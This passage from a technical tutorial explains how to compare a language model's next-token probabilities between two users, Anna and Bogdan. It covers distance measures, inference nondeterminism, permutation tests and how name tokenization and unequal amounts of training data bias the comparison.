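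Renormalising can also hide a difference between users. Suppose a chat assistant gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.20 for one user, but 0.06 and 0.02 for another because it is about to refuse the second user's request. Renormalising over these two words gives both users 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", so the probabilities no longer reflect the refusal.

Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how much renormalising over the valid answers changes calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Using one consistent rule to identify the model's answer, they found an average change of 0.114 over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The median change was 0.017, but the largest was 0.894. Renormalised probabilities are useful for studying how a model divides its probability among valid answers, provided that each user's coverage is reported with them.

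### Scoring a token that the list leaves out

Some interfaces can score a given text by returning the logprob of each token in it. The engineer could add " deploy" to the end of Bogdan's prompt and get its logprob, rather than only the bound from the top-k list. However, the probabilities used for scoring may differ slightly from those the software uses to generate text.

Price and colleagues tested this with vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Both generated 500-token texts with the same small Qwen model, choosing each token from the 20 most probable. The researchers then had each program score its own texts. SGLang's scoring call gave a probability of zero to 37% of its texts and vLLM's to 0.6%, even though a program can't generate a token that has zero probability. Scoring processes a whole text at once and takes a different path through the software, so a token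 near the edge of the top 20 can fall outside it and get a zero. When the researchers instead forced the same tokens through the ordinary generation process one at a time, no zeros remained.

Repeating the scoring call would not expose the problem, because it returns almost the same wrong number each time. The risk for a single token is lower than 37%, and would be about one in a thousand if the errors were spread evenly over the 500 tokens. But the engineer's risk is probably higher than that, because she would be using the call for an improbable token, the kind most likely to be near a cutoff. She should score "deploy" the same way for both users and check that the call reproduces Anna's 0.24 from the ordinary list.

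Generation settings can change the returned numbers too. Price and colleagues used a program that calculated logprobs after a custom step had altered the model's scores, so they had to record the originals separately. Banning certain words or restricting answers to an allowed list could have the same effect, so the engineer should switch such settings off for the probe.

### Answers with several tokens or several spellings

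In the games that Montero-Porras and colleagues used, models chose a number between 0 and 30. Some tokenizers split "23" into "2" and "3", so its probability is the product of two others:

$$P(23) = P(2) \times P(3 \mid 2)$$

The token "2" also begins every number from 20 to 29, so a single digit counted as the answer only if the next token ended the reply. In the office log, a line break ends each action. If the log contains both "review" and "review notes", the probability of the action "review" is the probability of the token "review" times the probability that a line break follows it.

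Getting the second factor usually takes another request, because a reply lists second-token alternatives only for the first token the server picked. If the server picked "email", the reply doesn't show what would have followed "video". The engineer has to add " video" to the end of the template and send it again for each user. Not every provider allows this, and Montero-Porras and colleagues dropped a large Qwen model for that reason.

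Suppose "video" has a probability of 0.10 for Anna and 0.05 for Bogdan, and "call" follows it with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40. Multiplying these gives "video call" a probability of 0.08 for Anna and 0.02 for Bogdan, a ratio of four. The ratio for the first token alone is only two. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. This makes it hard to compare a long answer with a short one, but it doesn't affect a comparison of the same answer between two users.

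The model can also write one answer in several ways. " email", " Email" and " e-mail" begin with different tokens but describe the same action, so the engineer should add their probabilities before comparing users. (Adding their logprobs would multiply the probabilities instead.) Otherwise, if a username in capitals made " Email" more probable and " email" less so, she could mistake a difference in spelling for a difference in behaviour. She should leave a fragment such as " e" out of the sum until a second request shows whether it leads to "e-mail" or "export".

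### Measuring the difference for one token

The simplest comparison is by rank. "Email" is first for both users, although its probability differs by 9 percentage points. "Review", "meeting" and "call" each rank one place higher for Bogdan, but only because "deploy" doesn't rank above them for him. Rank also doesn't distinguish a top token with probability 0.51 from one with 0.99, and far down the list a tiny change in probability can move a token by hundreds of places.

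The other common measures use the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that the model gives the same token for the two users. One can subtract them, divide the larger by the smaller, or compare their log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds gap} = \ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

For "deploy", Anna's log-odds are $\ln(0.24/0.76) = -1.15$ and Bogdan's are at most $\ln(0.03/0.97) = -3.48$, so the gap is at least 2.32. The table gives the sizes of the differences for all six tokens, without their signs:

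| Token | Anna | Bogdan | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| email | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| deploy | 0.24 | ≤ 0.03 | ≥ 0.21 | ≥ 8 | ≥ 2.32 |
| review | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| meeting | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| call | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| report | ≤ 0.03 | 0.03 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 1 | ≥ 0 |

All three measures put "deploy" first. They disagree about "email", which has the second-largest difference but, after "report", the smallest ratio, together with "review". They disagree more as probabilities approach 0 or 1:

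| Probabilities for two users | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 | 2.40 |
| 0.000001 and 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 |

The difference in probability shows how many more times in 100 an answer would appear, which is often what matters in practice. But the difference has little room to grow near 0 or 1. Montero-Porras and colleagues told models that a certain number was pre-selected and measured how far this raised its probability. In one game, the probability rose by an average of 0.58 when the number was not already the model's favourite, and by 0.25 when it was. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because a probability that starts at 0.80 can rise by no more than 0.20, so the contrast alone doesn't show that models resist suggestions they already agree with.

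A ratio works well for rare answers but understates changes in common ones. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a ratio of only 1.1, even though the combined probability of all other answers falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The log-odds gap is the same for this rise as for one from 0.01 to 0.10, which is its main advantage. Its weakness is that near 0 or 1 it can be large even when the probabilities barely differ. The last row of the table has the largest gap, but neither user is likely ever to see that answer. Tiny numerical errors can also produce large gaps at these extremes, so it makes sense to report log-odds together with the probabilities.

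None of these measures shows why a token's probability changed. "Email" may be more probable for Bogdan only because "deploy" is less probable. Comparing two tokens within each list can help check this, because the sum in the softmax formula cancels out. "Email" is 4.3 times as probable as "review" for Anna and 4.4 times for Bogdan, so its probability relative to "review" is almost the same. When the next token isn't "deploy", "email" has a probability of 0.68 for Anna and at most 0.63 for Bogdan. The clearest difference between the two users is that the model assigns a higher probability to Anna deploying software.

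### Measuring the difference between whole distributions

Other measures combine the probabilities of all tokens into one number. For the office lists, we use three categories: "email", "deploy" and everything else. We set Bogdan's probability for "deploy" to its bound. Anna's distribution is $P = (0.52, 0.24, 0.24)$ and Bogdan's is $Q = (0.61, 0.03, 0.36)$.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.21. It ranges from 0 to 1, and Price and colleagues give its concrete meaning as a reason to use it. Suppose the prompt is equally likely to name Anna or Bogdan, and someone has to guess which after seeing a single action sampled from the model. The best strategy is right with probability $(1 + 0.21)/2$, or about 60% of the time.

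The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, using the probabilities of one of them as weights:

$$\text{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence depends on which user comes first. It is 0.46 bits from Anna to Bogdan and 0.26 bits from Bogdan to Anna. It also depends heavily on probabilities that a top-k list doesn't show. If Bogdan's true probability for "deploy" were 0.001 instead of 0.03, the divergence from Anna to Bogdan would rise to 1.61 bits, and if it were zero, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence is therefore a poor choice for short lists with missing tokens, though it is common in machine learning, partly because the divergence between two long texts' distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

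The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P + Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \| M)$$

The JSD is the same in both directions and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no token in common. Here $M$ is $(0.565, 0.135, 0.30)$, the two halves are 0.030 and 0.049, and the JSD is about 0.078 bits, of which "deploy" accounts for 0.067. If Bogdan's probability for "deploy" were lower than the bound, the JSD would be higher, up to 0.136 at zero. Splitting "everything else" into separate tokens could also raise the JSD but not lower it, so 0.078 is a minimum and safe to report. Some software uses natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.693, and dividing its results by 0.693 converts them to bits.

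Many researchers compute JSD from renormalised lists. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this to track how a model's predictions shift from one token to the next as it solves a problem. The researchers combined the tokens from two top-50 lists and gave a token zero probability in any list that lacked it. They note that this can exaggerate the divergence when the lists share few tokens. For the two office lists, this method gives 0.153 bits, about twice the minimum, because it assigns zero probability to Bogdan deploying anything and to Anna starting with a report.

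The length of the list can greatly affect the estimated distance in longer texts. When Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang over 500 tokens, they estimated a total variation distance of 0.86 if both chose from the top 5 tokens, 0.59 with the top 20 and 0.45 with the top 100. In the shorter lists, much of the distance came from tokens that one program included and the other narrowly excluded. Two distances are comparable only if they come from lists of the same length and use the same categories.

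A single number for the whole distribution can also hide a change in a rare answer that matters. Suppose an agent's probability of choosing "delete" is 0.0001 for one user and 0.01 for another, and the other probabilities hardly change. The JSD is only about 0.005 bits, although the second user is a hundred times as likely to lose a file. Answers like this need to be compared separately, by ratio or log-odds.

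When answers have an order, such as times or amounts of money, JSD doesn't measure how far apart they are. If the model gives all its probability to 09:00 for Anna's start time, the JSD is 1 bit whether it gives all its probability for Bogdan's to 09:05 or to noon. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Montero-Porras and colleagues used it to check their main measure, dividing the distance between a model's choices and the suggested number by the same distance without the suggestion. This gave misleading scores when the model had already favoured the number, because the divisor was close to zero. One case scored −14.54, although the probability of the suggested number had fallen by only 0.04.

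## Separating real differences from numerical noise and chance

If the engineer sends Anna's prompt to a commercial model twice, she may get two different sets of probabilities. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (2025) describes a test that sent GPT-4o the same coin-flip request 10,000 times. The probability of "Heads" took 42 values, from 85.2% to 98.9%. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because those settings affect how the software picks a token after the model has computed the probabilities. On such a service, a gap of 9 percentage points between Anna and Bogdan could appear even if their names had no effect.

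### Why identical requests return different numbers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model computes millions of such sums for every token.

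A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this variation in batch size is the main reason identical requests get different results. The software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so a prompt gets slightly different scores when the server is busy. The company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

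A model's outputs can also depend on the hardware and software that run it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can change a model's responses. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same GPU with five different programs, one request at a time. The top token's logprob typically differed from a reference program's by less than 0.01, but the difference was much larger for some combinations of model and program.

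Providers also change their systems without announcing it. OpenAI's replies used to include a "fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months and found between 37 and 223 different ones for each of six model names, including dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean a new model, since the code also covers software and hardware. In the coin test, replies with two different fingerprints had mostly the same probabilities. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, so the engineer can't rely on it to detect changes.

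### How large the variation is

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying other requests, using four models and four types of GPU. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

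Those averages are too optimistic for a user probe, because most of the tokens had probabilities close to 0. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, which is where a probe with several plausible answers operates. The scores before the softmax varied by similar amounts at every probability, but the softmax reduces the effect near 0 and 1. If a token's score changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the other scores stay the same, its probability $p$ changes by about

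$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 0.50 by 0.025, but a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 by only 0.001. The log-odds change by 0.1 in all three cases, so noise that is too small to notice in a rare token's probability still shows up in its log-odds.

The size of the numerical noise also depends on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how the gap between the two highest scores changed when a small Qwen model processed a prompt in a batch of 32 instead of alone. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.084, and one in a thousand exceeded 0.375. With only two possible answers, a change of 0.375 would move a probability from 0.50 to 0.59. The changes were an eighth as large in float16, which stores more digits, and thousands of times smaller in a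 32-bit format. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produce their scores in bfloat16, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits.

GPT-4o's probability for "Heads" varied far more than these experiments suggest, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The engineer should therefore measure the noise on the service she uses by sending the same prompt perhaps 50 times.

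Repetition doesn't remove all numerical error, though. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the errors come from a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic, and that the text's length and the batch size determine which one is used. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap at 54% of positions and a batch of 32 changed it at none. If Bogdan's name has more tokens than Anna's, the software may always do the sums differently for him than for her, and averaging many requests wouldn't remove the error.

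An engineer with her own server can check for this by repeating the comparison in a 32-bit format. She can also remove the effect of other people's requests with software that always adds numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines used such software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### A permutation test for two sets of logprobs

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test for whether a provider has changed the model behind a service. It treats each returned logprob as one draw from a noisy distribution and compares two groups of replies:

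1. Send the same prompt $N$ times to each of the two models, requesting one token and its top-k list each time.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. Where a reply lacks one of them, fill in the smallest logprob in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the $N$ replies from each model.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all $n$ tokens:

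$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Put all $2N$ replies together, randomly relabel half of them as coming from the first model and half from the second, and calculate $S$ again. Repeat this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $S$ is at least as large as it was with the true labels.

If the models are identical, the labels are arbitrary, so the true grouping should look like any other. A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of random groupings separated the replies at least as much as the true one did.

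The researchers tried the test on five open-weight models and altered copies of them, mixing their prompts with other traffic to produce realistic noise. Using the single letter "x" as the prompt and ten replies per model, they could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. Changes made with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, were harder to detect because they alter the model less. Across all types of alteration, $S$ was higher for an altered copy than for an unaltered one in about 92% of random pairings.

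The letter "x" was unrelated to the fine-tuning conversation. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the test can detect that a model has changed without showing that it learned anything relevant to the prompt.

### From two models to two users

To compare users, the engineer keeps the model the same and puts Anna's name in half of the requests and Bogdan's in the other half. Suppose she sends four requests for each and looks only at "email":

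| | Logprobs of "email" in four replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.65, −0.66, −0.63, −0.66 | −0.65 |
| Bogdan | −0.49, −0.50, −0.50, −0.47 | −0.49 |

The averages differ by 0.16. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the true division and the same division with the groups swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three replies in each group, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so even a perfect separation could not reach the 5% level.

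For all six tokens in the 14:00 lists, $S$ is about 0.59. "Deploy" contributes more than half of that, even after the engineer fills in Bogdan's missing values with the logprob for a probability of 0.03. When she shuffles, she should move whole replies, because the probabilities in one reply add up to at most 1 and tend to change together. $S$ also gives a token with a probability of 0.001 the same weight as one with 0.5. This helps detect small changes, but a distance such as JSD better describes how much two users' predictions differ.

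The adapted test establishes less than the original. The original compares two services, which can run exactly the same model, so "no difference" is a realistic possibility. Prompts with different names will almost never produce exactly the same logprobs, because every token in the prompt affects the hidden state. Even two invented names would give a small p-value after enough requests. On a server with no noise, repeated requests would give identical logprobs for each name, so a difference between Anna and Bogdan in the fifth decimal place would produce the smallest possible p-value.

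A small p-value therefore means that the gap is larger than the variation between requests would explain. It doesn't show that the gap is large or that it comes from Anna's log, and a consistent arithmetic error could also produce it. Testing whether the gap would remain if the template were reworded requires a separate paraphrase baseline. A large p-value may only mean that the engineer sent too few requests.

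### Interleaving the requests

Shuffling the labels is valid only if the two groups differ in nothing but the name. Suppose the engineer sends all of Anna's requests in the morning and all of Bogdan's in the afternoon, and at noon the provider installs an update that raises the probability of "email" by 0.05 for everyone. Bogdan's average will be 0.05 higher because of the update, and the permutation test will count this as a difference between users.

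If she alternates between the names instead, the update affects the same number of requests for each name, and the increase cancels when she subtracts the averages. Alternating also protects against changes in server load during the day and against faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

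It is best to send requests in pairs, one for each user, and to randomize the order within each pair. A fixed order could itself create a difference, because some servers reuse calculations from an earlier prompt that began with the same text. In the permutation test, the engineer should then swap labels only within pairs. With ten pairs, there are 1,024 possible relabellings, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

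Large updates are uncommon enough that a short experiment will usually avoid them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, the chance of a change is about 0.2% in one day and 7% in four weeks. They flagged only large shifts, however, so smaller ones were probably more common. Interleaving requires no extra requests, but it won't cancel the effect of an update that alters how the model responds to one of the names. Recording the time of each request lets the engineer check whether the gap changed partway through.

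### Chance across thousands of comparisons

Suppose a company compares each of its 200 employees with a generic subject on 20 tokens, which makes 4,000 tests. At the 5% level, about 200 tests would give a false positive by chance if there were no real differences. The number could be well above or below 200 because the tests are related. For example, they all use the same replies for the generic subject, so an unusual set of those replies would affect every employee's results.

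The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each p-value then has to be below 0.0000125, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Ten pairs of requests can't produce a p-value that small. The company would need at least 18 pairs per employee, and hundreds of thousands of shuffles to calculate the p-values.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/4,000, the next with 0.05 × 2/4,000, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that result and every one before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false, although strong dependence between the tests can weaken this guarantee. If 500 of the 4,000 tests passed without a correction, up to about 200 of those results could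 be false.

Running fewer tests also helps. With one value of $S$ per employee, there are only 200 tests, and about ten would pass by chance. The count has to include everything the company tried, so if it ran three templates and reported only the one with the most striking results, the count is three times as large.

Nearly every name has some effect, so with enough requests, most of the 4,000 differences could pass even the Bonferroni threshold. The company would still not know which of them were worth attention.

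### Ordinary users as a yardstick

If we sort the employees by their results, someone will come first even if the differences are pure noise. If 200 measurements follow a bell curve, we expect the highest to be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. A result that high would have a probability of about 0.3% for an employee chosen in advance, but it is typical for the top of a list of 200.

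Measuring the top employee again with new requests removes much of this exaggeration, because noise that raised the first result is unlikely to raise the next one by as much. New requests don't help if the name consistently shifts the probabilities for some unimportant reason, because the same shift will appear again.

The spread among ordinary users gives a better standard. In the office, the engineer can compare the gap between Anna and Bogdan with the gaps between their colleagues. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a similar test when they monitored live services. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's own recent average, so a service that normally varied a lot needed a larger shift to be flagged.

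Suppose the log-odds of "email" at 14:00 have a standard deviation of 0.30 among the other people in the office. The gap between two randomly chosen colleagues then has a standard deviation of $0.30 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.42. The gap between Anna and Bogdan is 0.37. If the noise in a single request has a standard deviation of 0.084 and the engineer averages ten requests for each user, this gap is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, so noise almost certainly doesn't explain it. However, a gap of this size is ordinary for two people in this office. If the log-odds of "deploy" have a standard deviation of 0.40 among colleagues, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.57. The gap between Anna and Bogdan is at least 2.32, which is at least four times as large.

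A ranking gives a similar check without assuming a bell curve. If the engineer chose Anna before seeing any results, and Anna has the highest probability for "deploy" among 41 people, the ranking is some evidence of a real difference. An arbitrary member of the group would have a 1/41, or 2.4%, chance of ranking first. If the engineer chose Anna because she ranked first, the ranking provides no evidence.

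The model may have learned the colleagues' habits too, so the spread among them shows only whether Anna is unusual for the office. The engineer needs the invented names to get a baseline free of learned habits.

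## When the user's name is rare or split into pieces

Suppose the office model's tokenizer has a single token for " Anna" but splits " Bogdan" into " Bog" and "dan", so the model has to combine two tokens to represent Bogdan's name. "Anna" probably also appeared more often in the pretraining data, and perhaps in the log. Either difference can change the next-token probabilities even if Anna and Bogdan behave identically.

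Rare names are usually split into more tokens than common ones. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so a frequent name ends up as one token. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often each of 3,757 American first names appeared in the training text of four early models, or in approximations of it. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and its being a single token was as high as 0.835. In Wikipedia, the median count was 28,455 for white men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names.

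A model stores one vector for each token and adjusts it when the token appears in training. A single-token name has its own vector, but a split name shares its vectors with other words. If the office also has a Jordan whose name ends in the token "dan", his lines adjust a vector that Bogdan's name uses. The model can still distinguish the two. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which an early layer gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, and later layers use the result to look up what the model has learned about the person. For a split name, this lookup depends on the pieces being combined correctly.

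### Which names have a token of their own

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) made the largest count so far in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, using a method they call NameTrace. They ran 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052, or 0.8%, were a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names per tokenizer ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya-Expanse-32B. Some of the models share a tokenizer, so the 12 produce eight distinct tokenization patterns.

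Most of the half million names are very rare, so the researchers also looked at 7,469 names shared by at least 100 people and strongly associated with one gender and one racial or ethnic group. Of these, 49.8% of male-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of female-associated names. The share was 64.8% for white men's names and 12.1% for Black women's names.

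Frequency and length explain only part of this. With both held constant, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. However, the frequencies came from public records of people, not from the text used to build the tokenizers. If that text mentions men more often than women, some of the remaining gap may come from how often the names appear in it.

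The number of tokens in a name also depends on how the name appears in the prompt. Nayeem and Rafiei counted a name as a single token if it was one in any of eight combinations of capitalization and leading space. This gives Qwen3-32B 8,716 single-token names, but only 5,059 of them are single tokens when written with a capital letter and a space in front, as in "User: Anna". The engineer should therefore tokenize the whole template rather than the name alone.

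### Does the split itself change the output?

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, were early to treat a name's token count as a confound. Researchers who swap names in a prompt to test for racial or gender bias usually attribute any difference to the group the name suggests. But Nichelle and Nancy differ in both token count and the race people associate with them, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters.

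To separate them, An and Rudinger sorted 686 names by race or ethnicity, gender and token count. They used a version of BERT fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about social situations, in which the name shouldn't affect the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". This gave each name a profile of 736 such rates.

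They then tested whether they could tell from the profiles alone which of two groups a name belonged to. Accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every pair of groups, both for groups with the same token count but different demographics and for groups with the same demographics but different token counts. It would have been about 50% if names made no difference. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. An and Rudinger did not form the groups by frequency, so part of the apparent effect of token count could come from how often the model had seen the names.

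Nayeem and Rafiei matched names more closely. They built 200 pairs, each with one name that is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral models and one that all three split into two or three tokens. Both names in a pair belong to the same one of eight groups, formed by crossing four racial or ethnic categories with two genders. Within each group, they chose the 25 pairs with the lowest mismatch

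$$D = |\Delta c| + \tfrac{3}{2}\left(|\Delta r| + |\Delta g|\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(|\Delta \ell| + d\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two names, $c$ is the logarithm of the number of people with the name, $r$ and $g$ are the proportions of them who belong to its main racial and gender groups, $\ell$ is its length in letters, and $d$ is 1 if the names start with different letters and 0 otherwise. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

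The prompt resembles a user probe. It describes a task, such as reviewing fellowship applicants, and gives the same evidence for every candidate. It ends "In one adjective, [NAME] seems", and the researchers looked at the probabilities of a short list of adjectives in the next position. They combined these into a score,

$$S = \sum_a P(a)\,w_a$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability of adjective $a$ and $w_a$ is a weight between −5 and 5. For fellowships, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Moving 3 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would raise the score by $0.03 \times (5.00 + 3.13)$, or 0.24. In the clinical task a higher score means more concern about a patient, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.

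The main results don't come from the model's output. The researchers converted the hidden state at an intermediate layer into probabilities, using one layer per model that they had chosen with the first half of the pairs. They also calculated the same score from the final output. The table shows the average score for single-token names minus the average for split names:

| Task | Qwen3-4B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Ministral-3-3B, middle layer | All three, middle layer | All three, output |
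|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship (promise) | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring (competence) | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical (concern) | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending (trustworthiness) | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

At the middle layers, single-token names had higher average scores in all four tasks, and the pooled difference was positive in each of the eight demographic groups. But more than 90% of each average comes from Qwen. The effect is small in Llama and close to zero in Ministral.

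The last column matters more for someone comparing next-token probabilities. At the output, the fellowship gap is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the hiring and clinical gaps have changed sign and are larger than at the middle layers. In an extended test of eight models, split names had clearly higher output scores for competence in seven and for promise in six. A user probe could therefore find a difference between two names that is associated with their token counts, but the middle-layer results don't predict its direction.

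Nayeem and Rafiei also changed the hidden states. For each pair of candidates, they moved one name's hidden state towards, for example, "competent" and the other's away from it, then asked the model to choose between the two. The choice shifted as expected in all 200 pairs for Qwen and Llama and in 195 for Ministral. This shows that the models use the measured direction when they choose, but it doesn't show that splitting a name moves its hidden state in that direction.

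The researchers matched names on how many people have them, but could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training data. A name that few people have can be common online because of one celebrity, and such a name is more likely to have its own token. Matching makes it less likely that frequency explains the differences but can't rule it out, so the researchers do not claim that token count caused them.

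### When one user has far more data than another

Besides the name's frequency in pretraining, the number of lines about each user in the fine-tuning data matters. In the 14:00 lists, the model gave "deploy" a probability of 0.24 for Anna and at most 0.03 for Bogdan. Suppose the log gains two lines per person each working day, Anna has been in the office for twelve years, and Bogdan joined four weeks ago. To keep things simple, suppose also that each person deploys equally often at both times of day. The engineer counts the lines:

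| | Lines in the log | First action "deploy" | Share | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6,000 | 1,440 | 24% | 0.24 |
| Bogdan | 40 | 10 | 25% | ≤ 0.03 |

Anna and Bogdan behave alike, while their colleagues deploy first in 2% of their lines on average. The model has learned the habit of deploying first only for Anna, and predicts for Bogdan roughly what it would predict for anyone. The gap between the two predictions is a real property of the model and much larger than the noise, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Anna deploys more often than Bogdan.

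Bogdan's ten deploys are unlikely to be luck. If his true rate were 2%, the chance of ten or more in 40 lines would be about five in a billion. The log therefore contains good evidence of his habit, but training made little use of it. Each line raises the score of "deploy" in proportion to $1 - p$ if the person deployed and lowers it in proportion to $p$ if not, where $p$ is the model's current probability. If the model starts at 0.02 for both, the total pushes from one pass through the log are

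$$\text{Anna: } 1440 \times 0.98 - 4560 \times 0.02 = 1320$$
$$\text{Bogdan: } 10 \times 0.98 - 30 \times 0.02 = 9.2$$

Anna's total is more than 140 times Bogdan's. This calculation is simplified, because $p$ changes during training and other people's lines also affect the weights that process Bogdan's name. Those lines mostly pull his prediction towards the office average.

We can describe the result by how much weight $w$ the prediction gives to the user's own record:

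$$p_{\text{model}} = w\,p_{\text{own}} + (1 - w)\,p_{\text{others}}$$

For Anna, $w$ is 1. For Bogdan, it is at most $(0.03 - 0.02)/(0.25 - 0.02)$, or about 0.04. A low weight can also hide a difference between users. If another newcomer never deployed, the model might give nearly the same probability for him as for Bogdan.

Experiments with invented people show the same order of learning. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies and found that they first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people were born in each city. Performance then plateaued at the level a model could reach without learning anything about individuals. The models learned who was born where only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people.

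Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of invented people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their small models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. Bogdan's 40 lines fall in this range, but they show a habit and, unlike repeated statements of a birthplace, don't all give the same answer. There is no general threshold. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that user identifiers improved accuracy even on users with fewer than 50 reviews each.

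The model's overall loss doesn't reliably show whether it has learned about people like Bogdan. Lu and Zhang also trained models with less precise 4-bit arithmetic. On web text, these models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their loss was only about 2% higher. In the office log, Anna's lines count 150 times as much as Bogdan's in an average over all lines, so the average loss could be excellent even if the model predicts badly for every newcomer.

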